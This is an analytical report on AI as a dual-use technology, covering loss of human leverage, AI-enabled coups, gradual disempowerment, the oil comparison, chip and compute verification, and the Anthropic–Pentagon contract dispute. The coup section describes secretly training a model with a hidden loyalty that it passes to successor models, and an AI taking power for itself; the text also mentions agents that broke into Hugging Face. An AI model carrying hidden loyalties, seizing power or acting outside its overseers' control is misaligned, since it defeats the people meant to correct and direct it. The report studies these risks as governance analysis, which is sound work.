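Some experts take being surpassed by AI harder than others. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost a match to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Being the best seems to have mattered more to him than playing.

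The chess players' experience supports Danaher and Bostrom in the case of games. Nobody relied on chess players for food or medicine, so other people lost nothing they needed from the players when machines became stronger. Patients do rely on medical researchers. If AI could find a treatment this year, a scientist who insisted on finding it without AI, and took until 2040, would be letting patients die for a personal achievement.

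The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that much of an achievement's value comes from its difficulty and the skill used to overcome it. On her view, a climber achieves something by reaching a summit even if there is nothing useful at the top. For people who agree with her, much expertise would keep its value even if machines were better at the work. Restrepo describes what the rest would lose. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, and that work has given people the sense that others depend on them. Experts whom nobody needs could still enjoy being good at something, but many people trained for years because they wanted to be needed.

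## Whether power still depends on human cooperation

Being needed also gives people power. A ruler who can't do without soldiers, scientists and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing to help. The dual-use model's fourth assumption, that experts and operators have to cooperate before harm can happen, relies on people being needed in this way. AI that did their work could weaken that power. Someone who wanted to use force would need fewer people to take part, and a government that lived off the work of machines would have less reason to look after its citizens, even if nobody in it wished them harm.

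### People who did not go along

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and he distrusted the new warning system. Dwarkesh Patel uses the case to show what human judgement can prevent. He thinks the Soviet leadership would otherwise probably have retaliated and killed hundreds of millions of people. That is uncertain, because the leaders, like Petrov, had the chance to hesitate and could have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack.

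Patel's other example is the fall of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, when, he says, East German border guards refused to shoot. More exactly, nobody gave them a clear order. An official had mistakenly announced that people could travel immediately, and thousands came to the crossings. Harald Jäger, the officer on duty at Bornholmer Strasse, got no workable instructions from his superiors and opened the gate. Until then the guards had mostly obeyed orders. At least 140 people had died at the Wall in 28 years, most of them shot by guards. Guards had killed Chris Gueffroy as recently as that February.

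Repression sometimes goes ahead even when a commander refuses to take part. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent the troops in under other officers. Human reluctance makes repression riskier to order, but rulers have often found enough people to carry it out.

Scientists have some of the same power. In early 1939, soon after German chemists discovered fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing work on chain reactions, because he feared a German bomb. Enrico Fermi agreed reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans then published too. In 1940, after the war had begun, Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in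 a reactor. German physicists, misled by a poor measurement of their own, relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

Szilard, who wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, helped start the American project. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms. By then the physicists had done their work, and the government no longer needed their consent. Scientists can obstruct a project most effectively before it succeeds, and usually only if nearly everyone with the right skills joins in. If AI could do the research, even a unanimous refusal might not stop the project. For now, people supply most of the key ideas in AI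 research, so AI researchers, at least, could still obstruct a project they thought was wrong.

### Too few fingers on the button

Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful might run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Today's autocrats, he writes, need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He also worries that AI tools take so few people to operate that officials in democracies might get around the safeguards against turning armies and intelligence services on their own citizens. He still wants democracies to have AI weapons, within limits, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have them.

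Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar work out the danger in more detail in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings or at least stay in their barracks, and officials have to keep the country running afterwards. If AI can do this work, a small group could dispense with the help, and Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which it might get control of the AI:

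1. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. A president who replaced officials and soldiers with AI could have it obey the president and not the law.
2. Someone could build in a secret loyalty. A senior person at an AI company might train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help that person. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might buy the result without knowing.
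3. A few people could have sole access to the best AI. If AI sped up AI research, one company's unreleased models might far surpass everyone else's, and its leaders could put millions of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design before outsiders knew these models existed.

Secret loyalties in AI models have the least precedent. Spies and traitors are common, but a general who wants to plant them throughout an army has to recruit them one by one, and any of them may reveal the plan. A single successful act of sabotage is enough to give a model a hidden loyalty, which is then present wherever customers install the model.

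The plan also has practical weaknesses. Robots need spare parts, electricity and ammunition, and as long as people supply these, plotters who replace infantry with robots still depend on mechanics and truck drivers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the job and can't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time, so the AI could take power for itself. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one might go ahead anyway.

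### What it costs to watch everyone

Secret police have also needed many people. In 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informants. Patel estimates the cost of doing part of this work with AI. He assumes that America has 100 million surveillance cameras and a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera each year. Each frame is about 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, and a good freely available model costs about 10 cents per million tokens to run.

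Yearly cost = 100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $31.5 billion

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. For comparison, suppose people did the watching, each following ten screens for 2,000 hours a year.

People needed = (100 million cameras × 8,760 hours) ÷ (10 cameras × 2,000 hours) ≈ 44 million

Forty-four million workers would be about a quarter of the American labour force. At $35,000 a year each, they would cost roughly $1.5 trillion, nearly fifty times as much as the AI. A government that hired them would also have to tell them what it was doing.

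Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold a year, which would bring the cost of analysing the footage to about $3 million by 2030. Even if the price fell only threefold a year, the cost in 2030 would be under $400 million. His estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the footage, most of which belongs to shops and householders, and of identifying the people in it. It also leaves out the cost of acting on what the model detects. If the model wrongly flagged one frame in a million, the police would have over 300 million false alarms a year to handle. So surveillance will probably become cheap well before arrests do, and until machines can make arrests, a government will still need police who are willing to make them.

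The estimate also suggests that privacy has depended on a shortage of staff as well as on law. Americans have little constitutional protection for data they share with banks, phone companies and email providers. Patel says they have none, but the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for the location history of someone's phone. Much bulk surveillance is still legal, and it has been harmless mainly because nobody could read the results. For example, Amodei thinks the government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI could search them for signs of disloyalty.

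### Losing control without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no human or AI plots to take it. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well. First, people deliberately influence these institutions, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, the institutions can't run without people, so a government that neglects them too badly may run out of money or face a mutiny. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

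Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Firms and governments that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that insist on human workers and close human oversight, so even reluctant ones follow.
2. A smaller share of income goes to wages. People have less money with which to influence what the economy produces, and strikes stop working.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI and less from people's work, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them.
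4. Machines replace soldiers, police and officials who might have refused an order or bent a rule.
5. The companies that profit spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

The result might be fairly pleasant at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people are well off and public services run smoothly, but they decide less and less. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever and reach a wider audience, yet have little say in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them.

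Replacing workers with AI could cause harm without anyone misusing the technology. Each firm may obey the law and please its customers, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Such harm would contradict the dual-use model's assumption about wide peaceful use, as the harm from the power loom did. But factories still needed workers after the loom, so the weavers' grandchildren could go on strike, and politicians had to take notice. If AI took away workers' power to strike as well as their jobs, the harm would be of a new kind.

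*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar accounts, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress while people gradually lose power. This matters because a slow process gives voters time to notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each remedy depends on an institution that is under the same pressure. For example, people might use the state to protect their wages, but the companies that gain from automation will by then have more influence over the state. That is a reason to expect strong opposition, but it doesn't show that the companies would win. Democracies have sometimes broken up or heavily taxed companies rich enough to buy politicians.

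### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by considering the incentives of the powerful. They expect companies to stop hiring juniors and then lay off staff from the bottom up, until people contribute little to production. They argue that whoever controls the AI will then lose the incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as rulers of resource-rich states neglect citizens whose work they don't need to tax. Drago wrote in an earlier essay of the same title that AI able to do all human work would resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because only very wealthy organisations could develop it and a few of them would control it.

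Political scientists have argued about this "resource curse" for decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Such comparisons can mislead, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) answered that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to collect the profits themselves.

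On balance, the evidence that oil money has helped recent autocrats stay in power is fairly good, but the evidence that oil ruins established democracies is much weaker. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is. By 1900 Chile was getting half its public revenue from nitrate and iodine, and it had a powerful parliament, though few Chileans could vote.

If AI works like oil, people in autocracies have more to fear than Norwegians do. But there are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. First, oil brings in money without replacing workers. Norway still needs teachers and engineers, and in Qatar, where the state could afford to let citizens work little, foreigners make up about nine tenths of the labour force. Every oil state has still needed many workers, so the effect might be much worse in a country that needs hardly any. Second, Andersen and Ross's finding suggests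 that the danger is greatest when the government owns the resource, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. Governments would have to tax these companies, and might end up listening to them more than to voters or autocrats. Nationalising AI would make countries more like oil states.

### Votes, courts and pensions

Work does not guarantee power. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, but their labour did not get them a vote or a wage. People can also have influence without working. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and can't threaten to strike, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Pensioners have votes, property and a legal claim to what the state promised them, and if these protect pensioners, perhaps they could protect everyone.

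This is a good reply to Drago and Laine, and probably the most hopeful consideration here. Its weakness is that pensioners are a minority in a society that depends on other people's work. Their children earn wages and expect to grow old, and soldiers and judges come from the same families. Amodei thinks that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. If he is right, pensioners benefit from a guarantee that working people provide. A court that orders a government to pay pensions has no army and relies on officials to obey it.

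People could also keep their influence through ownership. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live off shares or a basic income while wages fall towards zero. But many people own almost nothing, and a basic income lasts only as long as the government keeps paying it.

### Why nuclear weapons did not do this already

One might object that the world has lived with extreme concentrations of force since 1945. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. Officers still have to carry out the order, but far fewer than a conventional war would require.

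Nuclear weapons are nearly useless for governing, however. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They cut him off from his nuclear briefcase, and the country had tens of thousands of warheads. But warheads can't clear a square or arrest a politician, so the plotters needed soldiers to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones that could pick out individuals would have been far more useful to the plotters.

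Amodei considers whether nuclear deterrence could still protect one country from another's robot army. He is not confident that it would, because very capable AI might find ways to locate submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons or blind the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall under foreign control through surveillance and propaganda, with no single moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. These are guesses about AI that doesn't exist yet. Even if deterrence between countries held, it would not protect citizens from their own government.

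### AI on the citizens' side

Citizens will also have AI, which they could use to read government contracts, prepare lawsuits, organise protests and spot lies. Patel would like to believe that this balances the state's advantage but doubts it. He thinks AI multiplies whatever people already have, and a government already has a monopoly on violence. Amodei agrees that people without powerful AI would find it very hard to overthrow a government that had it. Both may underrate what citizens can do while a government still has to win elections, because such a government is vulnerable to exposure and AI makes exposure easier. Better-informed citizens matter much less once a government can ignore elections.

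AI could also refuse orders, as a reluctant soldier might. Patel argues that AI systems need a robust moral sense of their own for this reason, though he admits that people disagree about which behaviour is virtuous and which is misaligned. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance, he predicted that such refusals would not hold the government back for long, because by 2028 at the latest it could run a freely downloadable model good enough to monitor camera footage.

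Copies of one AI model would usually obey or refuse an order together, whereas soldiers can decide individually. If an unlawful order needs 100 soldiers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the order goes instead to 100 copies of one model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its training makes it refuse, the chance that all of them obey is about 95 per cent, because the copies will nearly always act alike. This calculation exaggerates the difference, since real soldiers influence one another and a single refusal seldom stops an operation. But a commander who relies on one model needs only that model to comply. The commander can also test the order on it privately in advance and retrain it if it refuses, which East Germany's leaders could not do with their border guards before the night of 9 November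 1989.

The uniformity could also help. If developers managed to train a model that always refused to take part in a coup, every copy would refuse, whereas no army has ever been able to promise that all its soldiers would. Petrov's case is also encouraging because he corrected a machine's mistake, which a better machine might not have made. But whoever holds a model's weights can remove its refusals, so the safeguard works only if the would-be dictator doesn't control the training.

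### Signs that the leverage is going

Power still depends heavily on human cooperation in most countries. Armies consist of people, and personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue. Workers can still win limits on AI by striking, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023 after stopping work for 148 days. The fourth assumption holds for conquest and repression, but it has already failed for some computer attacks, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no human accomplices.

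For coercion, the most useful figure would be the number of people who must cooperate before an armed force can act, including those who maintain and supply it. If a few dozen people could keep thousands of armed drones in the field for months, the assumption that power depends on broad human cooperation would be false for that force. Independent testers could also give military AI systems plainly unlawful orders in simulation and publish how often the systems obeyed. They would have to test the versions that armies use, and look for hidden loyalties as well as open ones.

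The claim about gradual loss is harder to test, because governments neglect people for many reasons. Economists could compare regions where AI has replaced much of the work with similar regions where it hasn't, and see whether schools, clinics and roads get worse in the first group even though just as many people there can vote. Drago and Laine would have a serious case if spending followed tax receipts, but would be wrong, at least about democracies, if it followed votes. Another test would be a long strike in an occupation that AI could take over completely. Hollywood's studios gave way to striking screenwriters, but AI could not yet write usable scripts at the time.

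## Whether controls on materials and facilities carry over to AI

If doing harm requires the cooperation of fewer people, governments will depend more on controlling materials and facilities. They have done this fairly well with nuclear material and badly with germs. AI also depends on physical materials, since developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and some researchers hope that inspectors could monitor these as they monitor uranium.

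### Counting uranium

A country that enriches uranium for power stations has already done much of the work of making bomb material. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Raising that share to 4 per cent takes roughly two thirds of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent. Nobody can tell from outside the building whether a plant is producing reactor fuel or bomb material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore keeps accounts. As Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the buildings with their plans and install cameras. The central calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

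Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency regards 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent could lose 80 kilograms without any sign in the accounts, so inspectors also rely on seals and frequent visits. The method seems to work, since no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under the standard inspections, which began about 50 years ago.

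Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria each sought a bomb by building secret plants while formally under inspection. Iraq did some of the work in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Inspectors had little power to look elsewhere, partly because the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed how close Iraq had come to building a bomb, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors used these powers to find uranium particles at three Iranian sites, and Iran struggled to explain them. But proving that a country is hiding nothing is slow. For 2021, the agency had yet to reach a conclusion on 60 of the 132 states with the stronger agreement.

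Inspectors can't punish violators either. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA reports violations to its board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran, and a deal followed in 2015. The United States left the deal three years later, even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

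### Why germs are harder to count

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons by purpose, has no inspectors and no formal procedure for checking compliance. Members may share information and consult one another if they suspect a violation. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, which members had not detected through the convention.

A ban that depends on purpose can still have inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows peaceful use of the substances it covers, and its inspectors make routine visits and can investigate accusations. So politics explains part of the Biological Weapons Convention's weakness. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposal for verifying that convention because it feared verification would expose companies' secrets.

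Counting material would also help biological inspectors less than it helps nuclear ones. Uranium doesn't multiply, so the amount that enters a plant must match the amount that leaves or remains. A microbiologist can grow a large culture from a few cells within days and destroy it with bleach in minutes, so even an accurate count doesn't show how much a lab will hold a few days later.

### Telling uses apart, and the cost of looking

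In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why states have agreed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They use "dual-use" in the arms-control sense and compare technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian ends. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets when the technology is widely used.

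Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with long-range rockets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles, so the Americans demanded inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

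Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart (poor distinguishability), but the technology is not widely used across the rest of the economy and the military (low integration). In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal the secrets of their nuclear industry. They don't seem to have worried about losing other secrets, since inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Modern biology and AI have both poor distinguishability and high integration, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

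| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Spread through economy and armed forces | International control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Hard, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material | Narrow, mainly electricity and weapons | Accounts and inspections |
| Biology since 1953 | Hard, because the organisms and equipment are the same | Wide, especially in medicine and industry | A ban without inspectors |
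| AI | Hard, because one model can serve either end | Wide and growing | No comparable treaty |

Vaynman and Volpe expect international control of AI to fail because an inspector would have to see a system's inner workings to know what it was for, which might expose many other weapons and products. They suggest that states limit how others use AI rather than what AI they possess, though a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

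The theory fits the history well, but it is less certain to apply to AI. Vaynman and Volpe classified each technology themselves, and only five of their cases, including motor vehicles, fall in the dead zone. They also left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity. AI arguably resembles these excluded technologies at least as much as it resembles missiles.

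Inspectors also need to tell uses apart only if an agreement allows some and forbids others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, would forbid all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones for digging canals. Its monitors need only detect an explosion, and their sensors have picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. States could likewise limit every AI training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. They would give up far more benefits than they would by forgoing peaceful nuclear explosions, and that loss would be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the difficulty of checking compliance.

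### How far a chip resembles uranium

The idea of treating compute like fissile material owes much to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Hatz, the paper argues that chips offer leverage because, unlike data and algorithms, they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain.

The supply of chips is, if anything, easier to control than the supply of uranium, because many countries can mine uranium but the most advanced chips depend on two companies. The United States has used this concentration since October 2022 to restrict exports of AI chips to China, though it has repeatedly changed which chips it restricts. On 8 December 2025, American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The same day, President Trump said Nvidia could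 sell one of the models involved, the H200, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. It is hard to imagine a similar arrangement for centrifuges. The US government treats chips as both a danger and a commercial product, as one would expect of a technology with so many customers.

At about $30,000 each, $160 million worth of smuggled chips amounts to roughly 5,000. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, though developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that.

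Time needed = 10^25 operations ÷ (5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 per second) ≈ 58 days

The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. One smuggling network could supply enough chips to train such a model in two months. A training run a hundred times larger would take the same chips 16 years. Smugglers can therefore help a developer build a capable model more easily than they can help it match the leading developers.

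Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, but a big data centre is conspicuous. Some proposals would require monitoring of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 of these chips. The chips alone would draw some 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. But a developer who split them among ordinary-looking data centres would be harder to spot. Once trained, many capable models can run on a single server with eight chips.

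Another difference is that a chip can do forbidden work one day and permitted work the next. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, as they did in Iran, but a chip that has helped train a dangerous model looks the same as one that has forecast the weather. Inspectors therefore need a record of what each chip has done as well as an accurate count of chips.

Better algorithms cause more trouble, because they reduce the amount of computation that a given ability requires. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said that 4 can suffice, so the amount worth guarding has changed little in 80 years. Suppose instead that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months:

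Computation needed after 36 months = starting amount × (1/2)^(36/8) ≈ starting amount ÷ 23

The smugglers' 5,000 chips would then need two and a half days instead of 58. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that any fixed threshold will go out of date, and they propose lowering it whenever a new model matches an older one's test scores with less computation. But regulators would learn that the limit was too high only after someone had trained the more efficient model.

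Model weights, which are produced by running the chips, are the part of AI least like uranium. A trillion-parameter model can fit in a file of about a terabyte, which someone could carry on a portable drive or send over a fast connection in a few hours. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which then spent years building a plant. Someone who copies model weights already has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. According to Hatz, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* itself acknowledges that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel.

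### Logs, licences and resident auditors

Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, inspectors could still verify limits on the largest training runs. His method requires chips with a tamper-evident log, because computation itself leaves no physical trace. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in 2023 in which chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched those records.

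Inspectors would only need to examine a sample of chips. Suppose a developer secretly uses a share f of a country's registered chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors examine n of those chips at random.

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the share is 5 per cent, inspecting 60 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of discovery. If it is 0.5 per cent, inspectors need to check about 600, which is still manageable. The calculation assumes that nobody can falsify the log and that the hidden run uses registered chips. The sample would never include smuggled chips, just as the inspectors' list in Iraq never included the secret buildings.

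Baker argues from inspections and disclosures that states have already accepted. They let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker estimates that inspecting data centres would cost states about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

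He attaches two conditions. Engineers must first develop secure, affordable logs that don't expose secrets. Governments must also set up a modest system early, with powers they can extend, because the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* similarly recommends pilot studies, citing the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out ways of measuring each other's nuclear tests.

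Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips to prevent forbidden runs as well as record them. They propose offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new permit. They would also limit which chips can connect to one another, so that nobody can join many small groups into a large one. They also propose a worldwide register of chips and identity checks on buyers. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the hardware is not ready. Such locks would also not affect chips already in use.

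A chip's log can show that a developer trained a large model, but not whether the model helps people make weapons. To find that out, someone has to test the model and talk to the developer's staff. Hatz describes proposals to divide this work as some regulated industries do, with private auditors checking a company's management and security and public officials testing the models.

When METR investigated Anthropic, the company kept most of the best evidence out of the published report, even though it had invited the investigators in. A government forced to admit inspectors from a rival country would probably hold back much more, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts.

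### Reasons to expect failure

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were. Each country or company gains by going ahead with AI whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back, and nobody can force them to hold back. Nuclear weapons created the same dilemma, but Dasdan finds AI worse on all eight dimensions compared. For example, the AI race is cheaper to enter, and the same systems bring both wealth and military power.

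His main evidence is the war in Ukraine. Within two years, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to using thousands, while diplomats were still discussing limits on such weapons. This shows how quickly states can abandon restraint in a war, but it is weak evidence of what they might agree to in peacetime. The paper is also preliminary, and a score on eight dimensions depends heavily on who assigns it.

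A better reason for doubt is that disputes unrelated to the weapons can stop inspections. Russia halted New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to the other, and the treaty expired in February 2026. AI inspections would need more trust because they would put more commercial secrets at risk.

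Baker and the pessimists are partly addressing different questions. Baker claims only that states could verify rules on training with very large numbers of specialised chips, not that they would want such rules. That claim is persuasive if the logs work. Vaynman and Volpe are more convincing about agreements that would ban military AI and leave civilian AI alone. Neither kind of agreement would protect much against a model that anyone can download, and Kapoor and Narayanan say such models are at most a few months behind the best.

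States might also threaten to sabotage one another's data centres, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, but they would still need to know what was going on inside them.

### What existing rules control

American export controls on chips are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear controls, because they withhold a scarce input from particular buyers. Rules on AI models themselves mostly follow other precedents.

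The EU's AI Act has more in common with product safety law. The developer of a model above the 10^25 threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, test such models itself, order a company to withdraw one from the European market and impose fines. It can also change the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, which should help it keep up with better algorithms. But the threshold only identifies models that need attention, and a company may train as large a model as it likes if it manages the risks. The Act also exempts systems built solely for military use.

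American rules rely more on companies' cooperation. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Illinois has gone further by writing audits of AI developers into law. These audits come from finance, where an auditor checks whether a company's account of itself is true. They can reveal carelessness, but they don't prevent anyone from obtaining a dangerous model.

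None of these arrangements resembles the IAEA. An American auditor has no authority in a Chinese data centre, and the Commission can bar a model from Europe but can't stop its developer from training it elsewhere.

### What more inspectors could not fix

Smuggled chips and hidden data centres are harder versions of familiar problems. More customs searches would help, and intelligence agencies can look for unexplained demand for electricity, as they have looked for secret enrichment plants. The lack of a trace is also a difference of degree if engineers can build a reliable log. The difficulty of telling military from civilian uses is another difference of degree, as it is with biology.

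Algorithmic progress could turn a difference of degree into one of kind by reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Regulators can keep lowering the computing threshold in response, but each cut brings more ordinary computers within the rules. If a dangerous model ever needed no more computing power than a university department owns, inspectors would have to watch most of the world's laboratories and offices. Governments could then no longer control the materials in practice, even though they would still be physical.

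Controls on materials and facilities cannot contain AI models whose weights have already been published, because inspectors cannot retrieve every copy and the chips needed to run one are too common to guard. Anyone can email a genetic sequence too, but the recipient still needs skill to use it, whereas an AI model supplies much of that skill. Publishing a sufficiently capable AI model makes the third assumption of the dual-use model false for harms that need only software, such as cyberattacks. Inspectors can still control the plutonium or laboratories that other harms require, and this work becomes more important as skill becomes easier to obtain.

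Inspectors who account for nuclear material also assume that it cannot make plans, so when uranium is missing, they look for the person who took it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made their own plans, and a perfect register of chips would have shown where they were running but not what they were about to do.

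## What rules follow if AI is treated as a workforce

If AI is a new supply of labour, governments would need rules about whom it obeys and when it may refuse, which decisions it may make, who receives the income from its work, and how fast companies may use it to build better AI. Employers settle questions of obedience and pay for their staff, but such questions don't arise for a dual-use material like uranium. American courts have already had to deal with obedience in the case of AI.

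### The terms Anthropic would not drop

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

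In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded a contract with Anthropic that permitted "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for surveillance by AI, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

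On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second implies that it is essential to them.

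Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In the supporting memo, his under secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

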